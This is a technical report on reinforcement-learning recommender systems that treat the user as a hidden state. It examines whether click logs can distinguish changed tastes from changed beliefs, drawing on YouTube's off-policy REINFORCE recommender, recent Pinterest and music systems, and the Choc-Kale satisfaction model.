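# Hidden-state user models in reinforcement-learning recommenders: what they assume, and whether they can tell changed tastes from changed beliefs

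## The user as a hidden state, and two explanations of a changed click

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person, such as videos, songs, news articles or products, from a catalogue too large to browse. The classic design predicts from past ratings or clicks how much the person would like each item, then shows the items with the highest predictions. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) point out in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that most such methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Matrix factorization, one of the most popular, fills in the missing entries of a table with one row per user and one column per item. The table holds only one rating per user for each item, so it can't record how that rating changes over time.

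Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over many steps. A recommender built with it treats the user as changing from step to step, partly because of what it recommends. The variables that drive the user's present and future behaviour make up the user's hidden state (or latent state). The recommender cannot observe this state and has to infer it from behaviour, which can have more than one explanation. A woman who clicks on political articles more than she did a month ago may have come to care more about politics, or she may always have cared and have now found out that this feed carries good political writing.

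Much of the theory of these recommenders depends on whether their data can distinguish changed tastes from changed beliefs, and on what an optimizer will do when it can change the user.

### Recommending as a sequence of decisions

At each step, a recommender shows a user an item, the user clicks or doesn't, and the system records a reward, such as one point per click. Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2013), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, argued that this is a sequential decision problem rather than a prediction problem, because a recommendation can have effects long after the user has responded to it.

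The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. For a recommender, the action is the item it shows, and the state is whatever about the user affects what happens next.

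The aim is to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a click ten steps from now counts for about a third of a click now. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each step, which suits a recommender because users do leave. A recommender is myopic if it maximizes only the immediate reward ($\gamma = 0$) and long-horizon if it also counts later rewards. Only a long-horizon recommender can gain from steering, which means choosing recommendations for their effect on the user's hidden state and, through it, on later reward.

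An MDP assumes that the decision-maker always knows the current state, but a recommender never does. The partially observable version (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations and an observation rule $O(s,a,o)$, the probability of seeing response $o$ when the recommender shows $a$ to a user in state $s$. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) models the recommendation problem as a POMDP whose hidden state may include satisfaction, latent interests and awareness of items. The formalism thus puts the user's tastes (interests) and knowledge (awareness) into the same $s$ without marking the difference.

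The transition rule $T$ determines how the recommender can influence the user. In *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits*, Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020) let the user's state drift at random but leave the recommender's action out of $T$, so the recommender cannot steer the user. *Optimal Recommendation to Users that React* (2016), by contrast, gives each item its own hidden state, high interest or low, and recommending the item can move the user between the two.

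### From a history to a state estimate

Since the recommender cannot see the state, it has to work from the history of items and responses. Bayes' rule compresses that history into a state estimate, a probability $b(s)$ for each hidden state, and revises it after every step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,O(s,a,o)\,b(s)}{\sum_s O(s,a,o)\,b(s)}$$

Each state gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the response, and the transition rule then carries the weights forward. (Kaelbling and colleagues let the response depend on the state after the move instead of before it, and note that the two versions are equivalent.)

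Suppose a user is either keen on football, and clicks a football story with probability 0.6, or indifferent, and clicks with probability 0.2. The recommender starts by giving each state probability 0.5, so it predicts a click with probability 0.4. If it shows a football story and the user clicks, the probability that the user is keen rises to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75. Suppose also that one showing turns an indifferent user keen with probability 0.1, while keen users stay keen. The probability that the user is now keen is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775, and the predicted probability of a click on the next football story is 0.51.

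The prediction has gone up by 0.11. Of that, 0.10 comes from a better estimate of what type of user the recommender already had, and 0.01 comes from the chance that the user has changed. In a real system $T$ and $O$ are unknown, and the two parts are much harder to separate. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that in any system that learns as it goes, it is hard to distinguish better knowledge of the users from real changes in them, or from habits the system has trained into them because those habits serve its objective.

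Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a POMDP has no separate class of actions for gathering information. Showing the football story tested the user and may also have changed them, and a planner values both effects by expected reward.

Exact updating is feasible only in special cases, so practical systems approximate. Mladenov and colleagues allow the summary of the history to be anything the system uses to make decisions, including the vector inside a recurrent neural network, which reads the history one step at a time. They still call this summary a "belief state". That is normal usage in the field. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), for instance, uses "belief" for the recommender's distribution over types of user. But the term is easily confused with what the *user* believes, so this report uses "belief" only for users and calls the recommender's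 summary a "state estimate". A user can learn something without the state estimate changing, and in the football example the estimate would have changed a good deal even though the user had not.

### Taste, belief and the number they share

Taste is how much a user would value an item if fully informed about it. "Preference" means the same here, except where a source uses it more loosely. Belief is what the user thinks about the items or about the feed as a whole. Belief updating is a change in belief caused by new evidence while taste stays the same. Taste drift is a change in taste over time, whatever its cause.

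People decide whether to click before they have read the article, so they have to go on what they expect. Say that a feed's political articles are either good or poor. The user would get enjoyment $v$ from a good one and nothing from a poor one, and she thinks they are good with probability $q$. Her expected enjoyment is $q \times v$. A choice model is the assumed rule that turns a hidden state and the items on show into probabilities of choice, and the simplest one here sets the probability of a click equal to expected enjoyment, on a scale from 0 to 1:

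$$P(\text{click}) = q \times v$$

Taste and belief go in separately and come out as one number. If the articles really are good, $v$ is her taste for them.

In the example, a user clicks on politics with probability 0.3 before she first sees the feed's political coverage and 0.8 afterwards. She clicks on other news with probability 0.5 throughout. The feed shows her a short extract after she decides whether to click, so one showing counts as exposure even if she doesn't click.

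On the change-of-taste explanation, she knew all along that the articles were good ($q = 1$) but did not care much for politics ($v = 0.3$). The extract then made her like politics more ($v = 0.8$).

The same numbers fit a woman whose taste never changed. She would always have valued a good political article at 0.8, but she thought this feed was poor and gave its articles only a 0.375 probability of being good. Her expected enjoyment was 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. The extract convinced her that the articles were good, which raised $q$ to 1, and she now clicks with probability 0.8.

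Click records can't separate these two accounts. Suppose the feed shows other news, then politics, then politics again, and she clicks, passes and clicks. Both accounts give that record a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. They also agree on every other sequence of items and responses, because they give the same click probability at each step and the recommender chooses its next item from the same record. Randomizing the order of the items, or withholding politics from half the users, therefore doesn't help. Those experiments would show convincingly that exposure raises clicks, but not whether exposure changed the users' tastes or their beliefs.

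Mixtures fit as well. Her taste might have doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 while her confidence in the feed rose from 0.75 to 1.

Accurate information given in advance would separate the accounts. If the user is told truthfully, before the first showing, that the political articles are good, and she believes it, this sets $q$ to 1 and leaves $v$ unchanged.

| Account | Taste, before → after exposure | Belief, before → after exposure | Clicks, before → after exposure | First click if informed beforehand |
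|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste changed | 0.3 → 0.8 | 1 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Belief changed | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.375 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Some of each | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.75 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.8 | 0.4 |

The last column is the taste she had before exposure. A user can have only one first exposure, so in practice one would inform a random half of a group of new users and compare the halves. The test can fail in two ways. If users do not trust the note, clicks stay at 0.3 and learning is mistaken for a change of taste. If the note makes politics itself more appealing, a change of taste can be mistaken for learning.

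### Identification

Econometricians describe this situation in terms of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) calls two values of an unknown quantity observationally equivalent if, under the model, the same data could arise with either, even given an unlimited amount of the kind of data one has. The quantity is identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent. By extension, two models are observationally equivalent when they predict the same distribution for all the recorded data.

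In the politics example, unlimited data would give the exact click probability after every possible history. The quantity of interest is the user's taste before exposure. Values of 0.3 and 0.8 both fit those probabilities, so taste is not identified.

The product $q \times v$, her expected enjoyment, is still identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, an entry in the New Palgrave dictionary of economics, count a function of the unknowns as identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent cases, as this product does. A recommender can therefore learn expected enjoyment to any desired accuracy, and it needs nothing more if its only job is to predict clicks. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, the data also show that her taste was at least 0.3 before exposure and is at least 0.8 after it, so it cannot have been 0.3 throughout. Lewbel calls this set identification,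 meaning that the data narrow the possibilities without settling on one. But I would not rely on those bounds outside the example, because they come from its simple choice rule. They vanish if values have an unlimited range, as they do in many choice models.

Observing more users at their first showing would not separate the two accounts, because both predict 0.3 there. The estimate would only become more precise, with a standard error of about 0.1 for 20 users and about 0.005 for 10,000. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, makes the same distinction. A larger sample sharpens the inferences one can already make, but a new kind of inference requires either new knowledge of the population or a new way of sampling it. When two models agree wherever there are observations and differ only where there are none, he says, one can argue about which is more plausible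 or collect data where they differ. Here, that data would be clicks by users who were informed beforehand, which an ordinary log does not contain.

The problem is much older than recommenders. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of a sum of money and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a taste for fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, each with one of two tastes (own payoff only, or a strong concern for both payoffs) and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half. Under one of the three beliefs, both selfish and fair-minded proposers offer half, so experimenters can't infer a proposer's taste from that offer alone.

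The usual solution is an identifying assumption, a condition that the analyst imposes because the data cannot establish it. Economists favour the assumption that expectations are correct on average. In the politics example, suppose there are many feeds, and users think each has a 0.375 chance of being good because 37.5 percent of them are. After exposure, readers of the good feeds click with probability 0.8 and readers of the poor ones never click, which averages 0.3. Learning changes how clicks are distributed among feeds but not their average, so a rise in the average across all the feeds would have to come from taste. Manski is generally sceptical of the assumption, because a person trying to form correct expectations faces the same inference problems as the economist who studies her, and economists often fail to solve them.

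Other assumptions can also separate tastes from beliefs. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) drop the requirement of correct expectations and still recover both expectations and preferences from choice probabilities, using a model in which people make a series of choices based on their own beliefs about how their circumstances will change. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, compare people who are learning about a fixed taste with people whose taste evolves. Choices from a single period cannot distinguish either group from the general case of randomly varying utility, but repeated choices can, because each group's choices obey different restrictions. In simple repeated choices between brands, for example, learners show inertia, meaning that some of those who picked a brand the first time pick it again. The main analysis assumes, however, that past choices have no effect on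 current utility, which excludes habits and learning by trying things out. Frick and colleagues say that their framework extends to such effects. These effects are central for a recommender, because the worry is that what it shows today changes the user tomorrow.

So the politics example shows that clicks alone don't separate taste from belief, though they might with help. Anyone who claims to have separated the two should state what they relied on besides clicks.

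The distinction matters because helping a user learn what suits her existing taste is a different service from satisfying a taste that has changed. If she was learning, politics (0.8) suited her taste better than other news (0.5) from the start, and the feed helped her find that out, as a good reviewer would. If her taste changed, she was right at first to favour other news (0.5) over politics (0.3), and the feed reversed that preference and then catered to the new one. Whether this benefited her depends on which of her two tastes one counts. Engagement figures don't measure that benefit. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well if she stayed engaged. A long-horizon recommender also has the same incentive in both cases to show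 politics early, because doing so leads to more clicks later.

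## YouTube's off-policy recommender: a state built only to predict

A well-documented YouTube recommender increases engagement without separating taste from belief. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that picks from millions of videos and learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what people then watched. It is one of many programs that nominate videos. A separate ranking model scores all the nominations before any appear on the homepage or beside the video playing.

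The reward reflects user activity such as clicks and watch time, and a recommendation that the user doesn't click has a reward of zero. Each recommendation also gets credit for the rewards that follow it over the next 4 to 10 hours, so the system is long-horizon, but only within a day.

### From a watch history to a choice of video

The system summarizes each user as a list of numbers, the state vector $s_t$. The vector starts at zero, and a recurrent neural network revises it after each video that earned a reward:

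$$s_{t+1} = z_t \odot \tanh(s_t) + i_t \odot \tanh(W u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is a vector that represents the video, $W$ is a table of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates $z_t$ and $i_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new video to add. The network computes both gates from the old state and the new video.

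Each video $a$ also has a second vector, $v_a$. The policy (the rule for choosing videos) compares it with the state vector and gives the video the probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(s \cdot v_a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(s \cdot v_{a'})}$$

This formula is called a softmax, and $\theta$ stands for all the numbers that the system learns.

Strictly speaking, the recurrence updates an estimate of the user's state, though Chen and colleagues call it a model of the user's "state transition". As in the football example, the same update can reflect better knowledge of the user, a real change in the user, or both, and nothing in the network's training teaches it to distinguish them.

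### Learning from another recommender's choices

Let $h_t$ be the recorded history before step $t$, $a_t$ the video that the system shows and $y_t$ the user's response. A whole sequence $\tau$ of videos and responses has probability

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(y_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the softmax evaluated at the state vector for that history, and $p$ is the unknown rule by which users respond. The system should choose $\theta$ to maximize the expected total reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$.

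To find out which way to adjust $\theta$, one takes the gradient. The gradient of $P_\theta$ equals $P_\theta$ times the gradient of $\log P_\theta$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy terms in that sum depend on $\theta$, so the user's response rule disappears:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big], \qquad R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$$

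$R_t$ leaves out rewards from before step $t$, which the choice at $t$ could not have affected. Chen and colleagues include the discount $\gamma$ to make the estimate less noisy. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which raises the probability of each choice in proportion to the reward that followed and needs no model of the user.

The training method needs sequences that the current policy produced, but YouTube's learner doesn't have them. It trains on hours-old batches of data from earlier versions of itself and from quite different recommenders. Unless the learner corrects for this, its recommendations are biased towards what those systems chose. Chen and colleagues simulate ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and a logging policy that chooses the worst ones most often. Without a correction, the learner ends up choosing each item with probability proportional to its reward times its logged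 frequency, which is 4.5 percent for the best item and 13.6 percent for each of the two in the middle. The correction makes it settle on the best item instead.

The correction is importance weighting, which counts each logged example more heavily if the new policy $\pi$ would produce it more often than the logging policy $\beta$ did. The full weight has three factors:

$$\omega_t = \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\beta}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

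The first compares how often users reach state $s_t$ under the two policies. The second compares how likely each policy is to choose the logged video in that state, and the third does the same for all later choices.

With the full weight the estimate is right on average, but it can be hopelessly noisy. If $\pi$ is twice as likely as $\beta$ to make each of 20 choices, the weight is about a million, and a handful of sequences decides the result. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the middle factor, in what they call a first-order approximation:

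$$\nabla J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The error this introduces is small if the new policy stays close to the old one. They also cap the ratio at $e^3$, about 20. Since YouTube can't log $\beta$ for every recommender involved, a second softmax estimates it from the same state vector.

### A page of videos, and the live tests

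YouTube shows a page of videos at a time, and a learner that aims for the single best video puts nearly all its probability there. Chen and colleagues imagine drawing $K$ videos independently from the softmax and removing duplicates. A video then appears on the page with probability $\alpha = 1 - (1-\pi)^K$. Raising $\alpha$ instead of $\pi$ multiplies each update by the derivative of $\alpha$ with respect to $\pi$:

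$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K = 16$, a video that has probability 0.001 gets an update nearly 16 times as large. At probability 0.2, the video has a 97 percent chance of appearing, and the multiplier falls to about 0.56, so other videos can gain probability. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video per page and that a video's expected return doesn't depend on the other videos on the page.

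Chen and colleagues tested these changes on live traffic. Most of the improvements became the baseline for the next experiment, so the effects in the table don't add up to a total.

| Change | Compared with | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory data in training | Data from deterministic serving | +0.07% | – |
| Weighting by $\pi/\beta$ | No such weighting | No significant change | +0.53% |
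| Top-K correction, $K = 16$ | Weighting by $\pi/\beta$ alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| $K = 1$ | $K = 16$ | −0.66% | – |
| Cap on $\pi/\beta$ raised to $e^5$ | Cap of $e^3$ | −0.52% | – |

The weighting step also nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old model's top-ranked videos, so it did reduce the tendency to nominate videos because earlier models had nominated them.

Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that none of these tests isolates a gain from planning over a changing user. The weighting step changed which videos the system nominated, and the top-K step changed how it spread its nominations over a page. Both could help a myopic recommender just as much. The simulations have no user state, and Chen and colleagues report no test that varies the discount factor. An experiment to isolate the gain from planning would compare two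 copies of the system, one that credits a video with the next several hours of reward and one that credits it with only the immediate reward.

Facebook's Horizon platform, which Rawat also describes, includes a check that takes less work and runs before any policy is trained. It fits a model to the logs to predict the next state and reward. If no feature of the state helps predict the next state, the problem has no sequential structure to learn. If no feature both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward, choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is enough. Passing the check would suggest that planning ahead could help, but either a change in taste or a change in belief could produce that result.

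### What the log identifies

Suppose the log were unlimited. The expected reward of a new policy would then be

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid h_t)} \sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The ratio compares the probability of the same sequence under two policies. The user's response rule $p$ appears in both probabilities, so it cancels. Under three assumptions, one can therefore work out the reward a policy would get without knowing why users respond as they do.

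The first assumption is that logged actions depend only on the recorded history, apart from pure chance. Rawat calls this sequential exchangeability. The assumption would fail if, for example, another YouTube recommender picked videos using people's recent searches, which this system doesn't record. The system's log would then make those videos look better than they are, because they were shown to people who already wanted them.

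The logging policy must also sometimes take the actions being evaluated, since reweighting the logs cannot supply outcomes for actions that were never taken. Some of YouTube's recommenders don't meet this requirement on their own, because they always choose the same video in the same state. Chen and colleagues argue that a mixture of such recommenders, or one that changes over time, behaves like a random policy. That works only if the reason the choices differ is unrelated to the user. Deliberate randomness is safer, and Chen and colleagues found that sampling recommendations from the softmax on a slice of traffic did not measurably reduce watch time.

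Finally, the state vector $s_t$ has to be a sufficient summary of the history $h_t$, because the formula above uses the whole history and the system uses only the vector. Two histories with the same vector must lead to the same future responses and have the same chances of each logged choice. This is doubtful, because the network skips videos that earned no reward, which Chen and colleagues justify by saying that users are unlikely to notice them. In the politics example, a user who passes over a political story still sees an extract, and her chance of clicking on the next political story rises from 0.3 to 0.8. YouTube's network would skip the story she passed over, so her vector would be the same as if the feed had never shown her any politics.

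The vector also tends to lose old information. In *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how much probability a recommender of this type gave to videos from providers the user had watched before. It was about 6 percent for the provider of the latest video and under 2 percent for one from more than 100 videos back. This decline alone doesn't show that the vector loses useful information, because old interests may matter less. But Chang and colleagues also hid the most recent videos from the network during training, which forced it to use older ones. They report that this improved users' long-term experience in live tests, measured by daily active users. The older history evidently held useful information that the original vector had missed.

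Even if all three assumptions hold, they identify only how much engagement a policy yields. In the politics example, three political stories in a row yield 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.9 expected clicks, compared with 1.5 for three non-political stories. These totals are the same whether exposure changed the user's taste or her belief, because both accounts have the same response rule $p$.

The trained state vector doesn't show which changes are in taste and which are in belief either. If a user's vector is (2, 1) and a video's is (1, 0.5), the score that enters the softmax is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. Replacing the user's coordinates with their sum and difference, (3, 1), and the video's with half their sum and half their difference, (0.75, 0.25), leaves the score at 2.5. If the user's original coordinates had been labelled "taste" and "belief", each new coordinate would mix the two, but the recommendations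 would be the same.

The same holds for any reversible relabelling $s' = g(s)$. Let the new policy be $\pi'(a \mid s') = \pi(a \mid g^{-1}(s'))$. If the old network updates the state by $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$, let the new one use $f'(s', u) = g(f(g^{-1}(s'), u))$. The two systems then give every video the same probability after every history. YouTube's network can't represent every such $f'$, but it can when $g$ only reorders the coordinates or reverses the sign of any of them. We therefore can't assume that a higher value on a coordinate means a keener user.

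The network computes the vector from the watch history, which can be identical for a user whose taste changed and a user whose belief changed. When the histories are identical, no combination of the vector's coordinates can distinguish the two users.

### Credit under the old policy

The identification argument uses the full weight, while the deployed system keeps one factor out of three. Averaged over the log, its update is the gradient of

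$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\beta}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\beta(s,a)\Big]$$

with the logged states held fixed. $Q^\beta(s,a)$ is the expected reward from showing $a$ now and letting the *old* recommender make every later choice. Each video therefore gets credit for what followed it under the old policy, among the users whom the old policy had produced.

The politics example shows this problem. Suppose there are three steps with no discounting, the state records whether the user has seen the feed's political coverage, and the logging policy shows politics 10 percent of the time. Under that policy, a user who has seen politics yields 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 expected clicks per step. Showing politics first is worth 0.3 + 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.36 expected clicks, while showing other news first is worth 0.5 + 0.48 + 0.485 = 1.465, so the learner moves away from politics at the first step.

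But the best plan is to recommend politics three times, which is worth 1.9. The logging policy rarely followed a first political story with another, so in the log the first story gets little credit for the later clicks it makes possible. Dropping the ratios for later choices causes this part of the error.

Dropping the first factor, the change in which states users reach, causes a different problem by giving states the wrong weight in training. By the second step, only 10 percent of logged users have seen politics, but all of them would have under a policy that starts with politics. The missing ratio for users who have seen politics is 1/0.1 = 10, so they get a tenth of the weight they should have. This wouldn't matter if the system learned a separate rule for each state. But a neural network shares its parameters across all users and fits the common states better than the rare ones, so it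 is least reliable for the kind of user that a change of policy would make common.

Retraining can repair much of this. In the first round, the learner already finds that politics is the better choice for users who have seen some (0.8 against 0.5). Once the system consistently shows those users more politics, and still shows politics first to a few people, the logs of those few have a value close to 1.9, against about 1.5 for the rest. The next round of training will then favour politics from the start. The approximation therefore slows the learning of long-run influence but does not prevent it. YouTube's model retrains continuously, on data less than a day old. But in the live tests of its off-policy training, the test groups were so small that almost all the training data came from users of the old model, so those tests provide little evidence about effects that build up over rounds. A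 change in taste that takes weeks to produce a benefit would also lie beyond a 10-hour horizon in any case.

### Longer horizons since 2025

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) restore some of the later ratios in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. They train a music recommender on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions. The state is the user's recorded history, which a transformer (a network that can use any earlier event directly) processes in chunks of up to 512 events. Each event includes the track, whether the user liked it and how much of it they played. The history also includes tracks that users found themselves, though the system treats only recommendations as its actions.

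The weight is the current track's ratio multiplied by the ratios of up to nine later tracks. Matveev and colleagues had no live test, so they rely on estimates of the reward per session. The direct method trains a model of user feedback and uses it to simulate sessions. The doubly robust method combines that model with reweighted outcomes from the log.

| Training method | Direct method | Doubly robust |
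|---|---|---|
| Predict the next track | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Predict the next track the user enjoys | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE, 1 ratio | 0.5385 | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE, 10 ratios | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE, 15 ratios | 0.5395 | 0.6295 |

Going from one ratio to ten adds less than 1 percent, and the results have no standard errors. Sessions in the test data actually earned 0.5855. Taken at face value, the direct method estimates that every new policy does worse than the old system, while the doubly robust method estimates that every one does better. The gap between the two estimates is larger than any difference between the training methods.

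Matveev and colleagues also state that processing a whole session in one pass avoids the bias from ignoring which states users reach. This seems to be a mistake. When the state is the full history, the ratio $d^\pi/d^\beta$ is the product of the ratios for earlier choices, and they drop those ratios to reduce noise. A single pass computes the states more efficiently, but the old recommender still determined which histories are in the data.

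They also cap the weight severely, at 0.5, which is below the value of 1 that every example has at the start, when the new policy is a copy of the estimated logging policy. The correction can therefore reduce the influence of sequences that the new policy has made unlikely, but not increase the influence of those it has made more likely.

Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, has used two other approaches. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as a fixed vector for the user's interests plus the last $L$ recommended items and the user's responses to them. The system uses Pinterest's existing prediction model as a simulated user. It shows the simulated user an item, adds the item and the predicted response to the list, and repeats. A second network, initialized with the existing model's weights, learns to predict the total reward for the session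 instead of the next response.

In a live test on a video platform, this policy raised the number of videos watched for more than 10 seconds by 15.81 percent compared with a supervised recommender. This test is closer to the comparison missing at YouTube, but the gain could still come from better ordering within a session, without any change in taste. The simulated user changes only through the list of recent items. If the real recommender chose those items using older history that the state leaves out, an existing interest can appear in the simulator as an effect of the recommendation.

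Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, avoid REINFORCE because they consider it hard to train and to deploy across different parts of the site. They compute a "downstream reward" from the log, such as the discounted number of saves, downloads and screenshots in the rest of the session. A supervised model learns to predict this reward, and the ranking adds its prediction to the predictions of immediate engagement. This model estimates later reward under the recommender that produced the log, so it has the same limitation as YouTube's approximation.

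The evidence for a longer horizon is more direct here, because some control groups ranked items by immediate engagement alone. Adding downstream rewards raised the number of successful sessions (those with at least one meaningful action, such as a save) by 0.15 percent for related images and 0.14 percent for notifications. These gains are small, and planning may not explain all of them. Saves and downloads could be better signs of present interest than the immediate responses that the control model predicted.

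For another of Pinterest's rewards, Wang and colleagues group each user's past activity into clusters of interests and give extra weight in training to engagement with items far from every cluster. In a live test, the share of weekly users active in two or more areas rose by 0.18 percent. The reward is the same whether the user has acquired a new taste or has discovered that Pinterest serves an old one.

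## The Choc-Kale model: satisfaction as a slow hidden state

The Choc-Kale model, from a 2019 paper by Mladenov and colleagues at Google, is a deliberately simple model of a user with one hidden variable. The team chose this variable to represent satisfaction, whereas nobody chose what the coordinates of YouTube's state vector should represent. The recommender can show two kinds of item. "Choc" (chocolate) items, by which the team means manipulative, provocative or distracting content, get more engagement now but gradually lower satisfaction. "Kale" items get less engagement now but gradually raise satisfaction.

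### The equations and a short run

The model keeps a running score $p$ of the user's net exposure to Kale. Each Kale item adds 1, each Choc item subtracts 1, and the old score fades by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_{t+1} = \beta p_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = +1 \text{ for Kale},\ -1 \text{ for Choc}$$

The fading keeps $p$ between $-1/(1-\beta)$ and $1/(1-\beta)$. Satisfaction is an S-shaped function of the score, and $\tau$ sets how steeply it rises:

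$$s(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau p}}$$

Expected engagement with an item is $s\mu_a$, where $\mu_a$ is a constant for that kind of item, and random noise comes on top.

The team's main experiment uses $\beta = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.25$, $\mu_{\text{Choc}} = 8$ and $\mu_{\text{Kale}} = 2$. The table applies those values to a user who starts at $p = 0$. Each cell gives expected engagement, with satisfaction in brackets.

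| Step | Always Choc | Always Kale | Kale, Kale, Choc, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 (0.50) | 1.00 (0.50) | 1.00 (0.50) |
| 2 | 3.50 (0.44) | 1.12 (0.56) | 1.12 (0.56) |
| 3 | 3.07 (0.38) | 1.23 (0.62) | 4.93 (0.62) |
| 4 | 2.69 (0.34) | 1.33 (0.66) | 1.09 (0.54) |
| 5 | 2.38 (0.30) | 1.41 (0.70) | 1.20 (0.60) |
| 6 | 2.11 (0.26) | 1.47 (0.74) | 5.20 (0.65) |
| Long-run average | 0.61 | 1.85 | 2.86 |

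A myopic recommender always shows Choc, because Choc yields four times as much reward as Kale at any level of satisfaction. Always showing Choc is also the best of the three plans over six steps. The mixed plan's running total doesn't overtake it until the twelfth step, but in the long run always showing Choc is the worst of the three.

Mladenov and colleagues find that Kale is the better choice when satisfaction is low and Choc is better above some level, so always showing Kale isn't optimal either. The best long-horizon policy shows Kale until satisfaction is high enough, then shows Choc, even though Choc lowers satisfaction again.

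### Why the long-run effect is hard to learn

Suppose a recommender will show an even mix of Choc and Kale from the next step on, and has to pick one item now for a user at $s = 0.5$. Choc earns 3 more than Kale immediately, but it leaves $p$ lower by 2 and satisfaction lower by 0.12 at the next step, which reduces expected engagement by about 0.6. That loss shrinks by about a tenth with each step, and with a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ the losses add up to about 5.4. Kale is better by 2.4, out of a discounted total of about 250, so a learner has to estimate values to within 1 percent to choose correctly.

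Real users probably change far more slowly than the modeled user. With $\beta = 0.9$, an item loses half its influence in about seven steps. If a user saw 20 recommendations a day and an item took a month to lose half its influence, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.9988. Swapping one item would then move satisfaction by 0.0014 instead of 0.12, if the range of satisfaction stayed the same. Mladenov and colleagues say a policy can influence the hidden state over horizons of up to 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

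The recommender also has to estimate satisfaction from noisy engagement, and its summary of the history will leave something out. The estimated value of an action then depends on the logging policy, even for the same kind of user under the same rules. For example, a crude summary might record only the last item shown. If the logging policy showed Kale 90 percent of the time, a user whose last item was Choc still has satisfaction of about 0.82, and another Choc item earns about 6.6. If the policy showed Choc 90 percent of the time, a user with the same summary has satisfaction of about 0.11, and the next Choc item earns about 0.9.

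A standard way to measure the quality of a summary $\phi(H)$ of the history $H$ is to compare what each predicts about the next hidden state. The summary is $\varepsilon$-sufficient if, for every history,

$$\big|\,p(s_{t+1} \mid H_t) - p(s_{t+1} \mid \phi(H_t))\,\big|_{TV} < \varepsilon$$

where the subscript stands for total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Mladenov and colleagues take from earlier work a bound on the resulting error in value:

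$$\big|V^*(\phi(H)) - \hat V(\phi(H))\big| \le \frac{2\varepsilon\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

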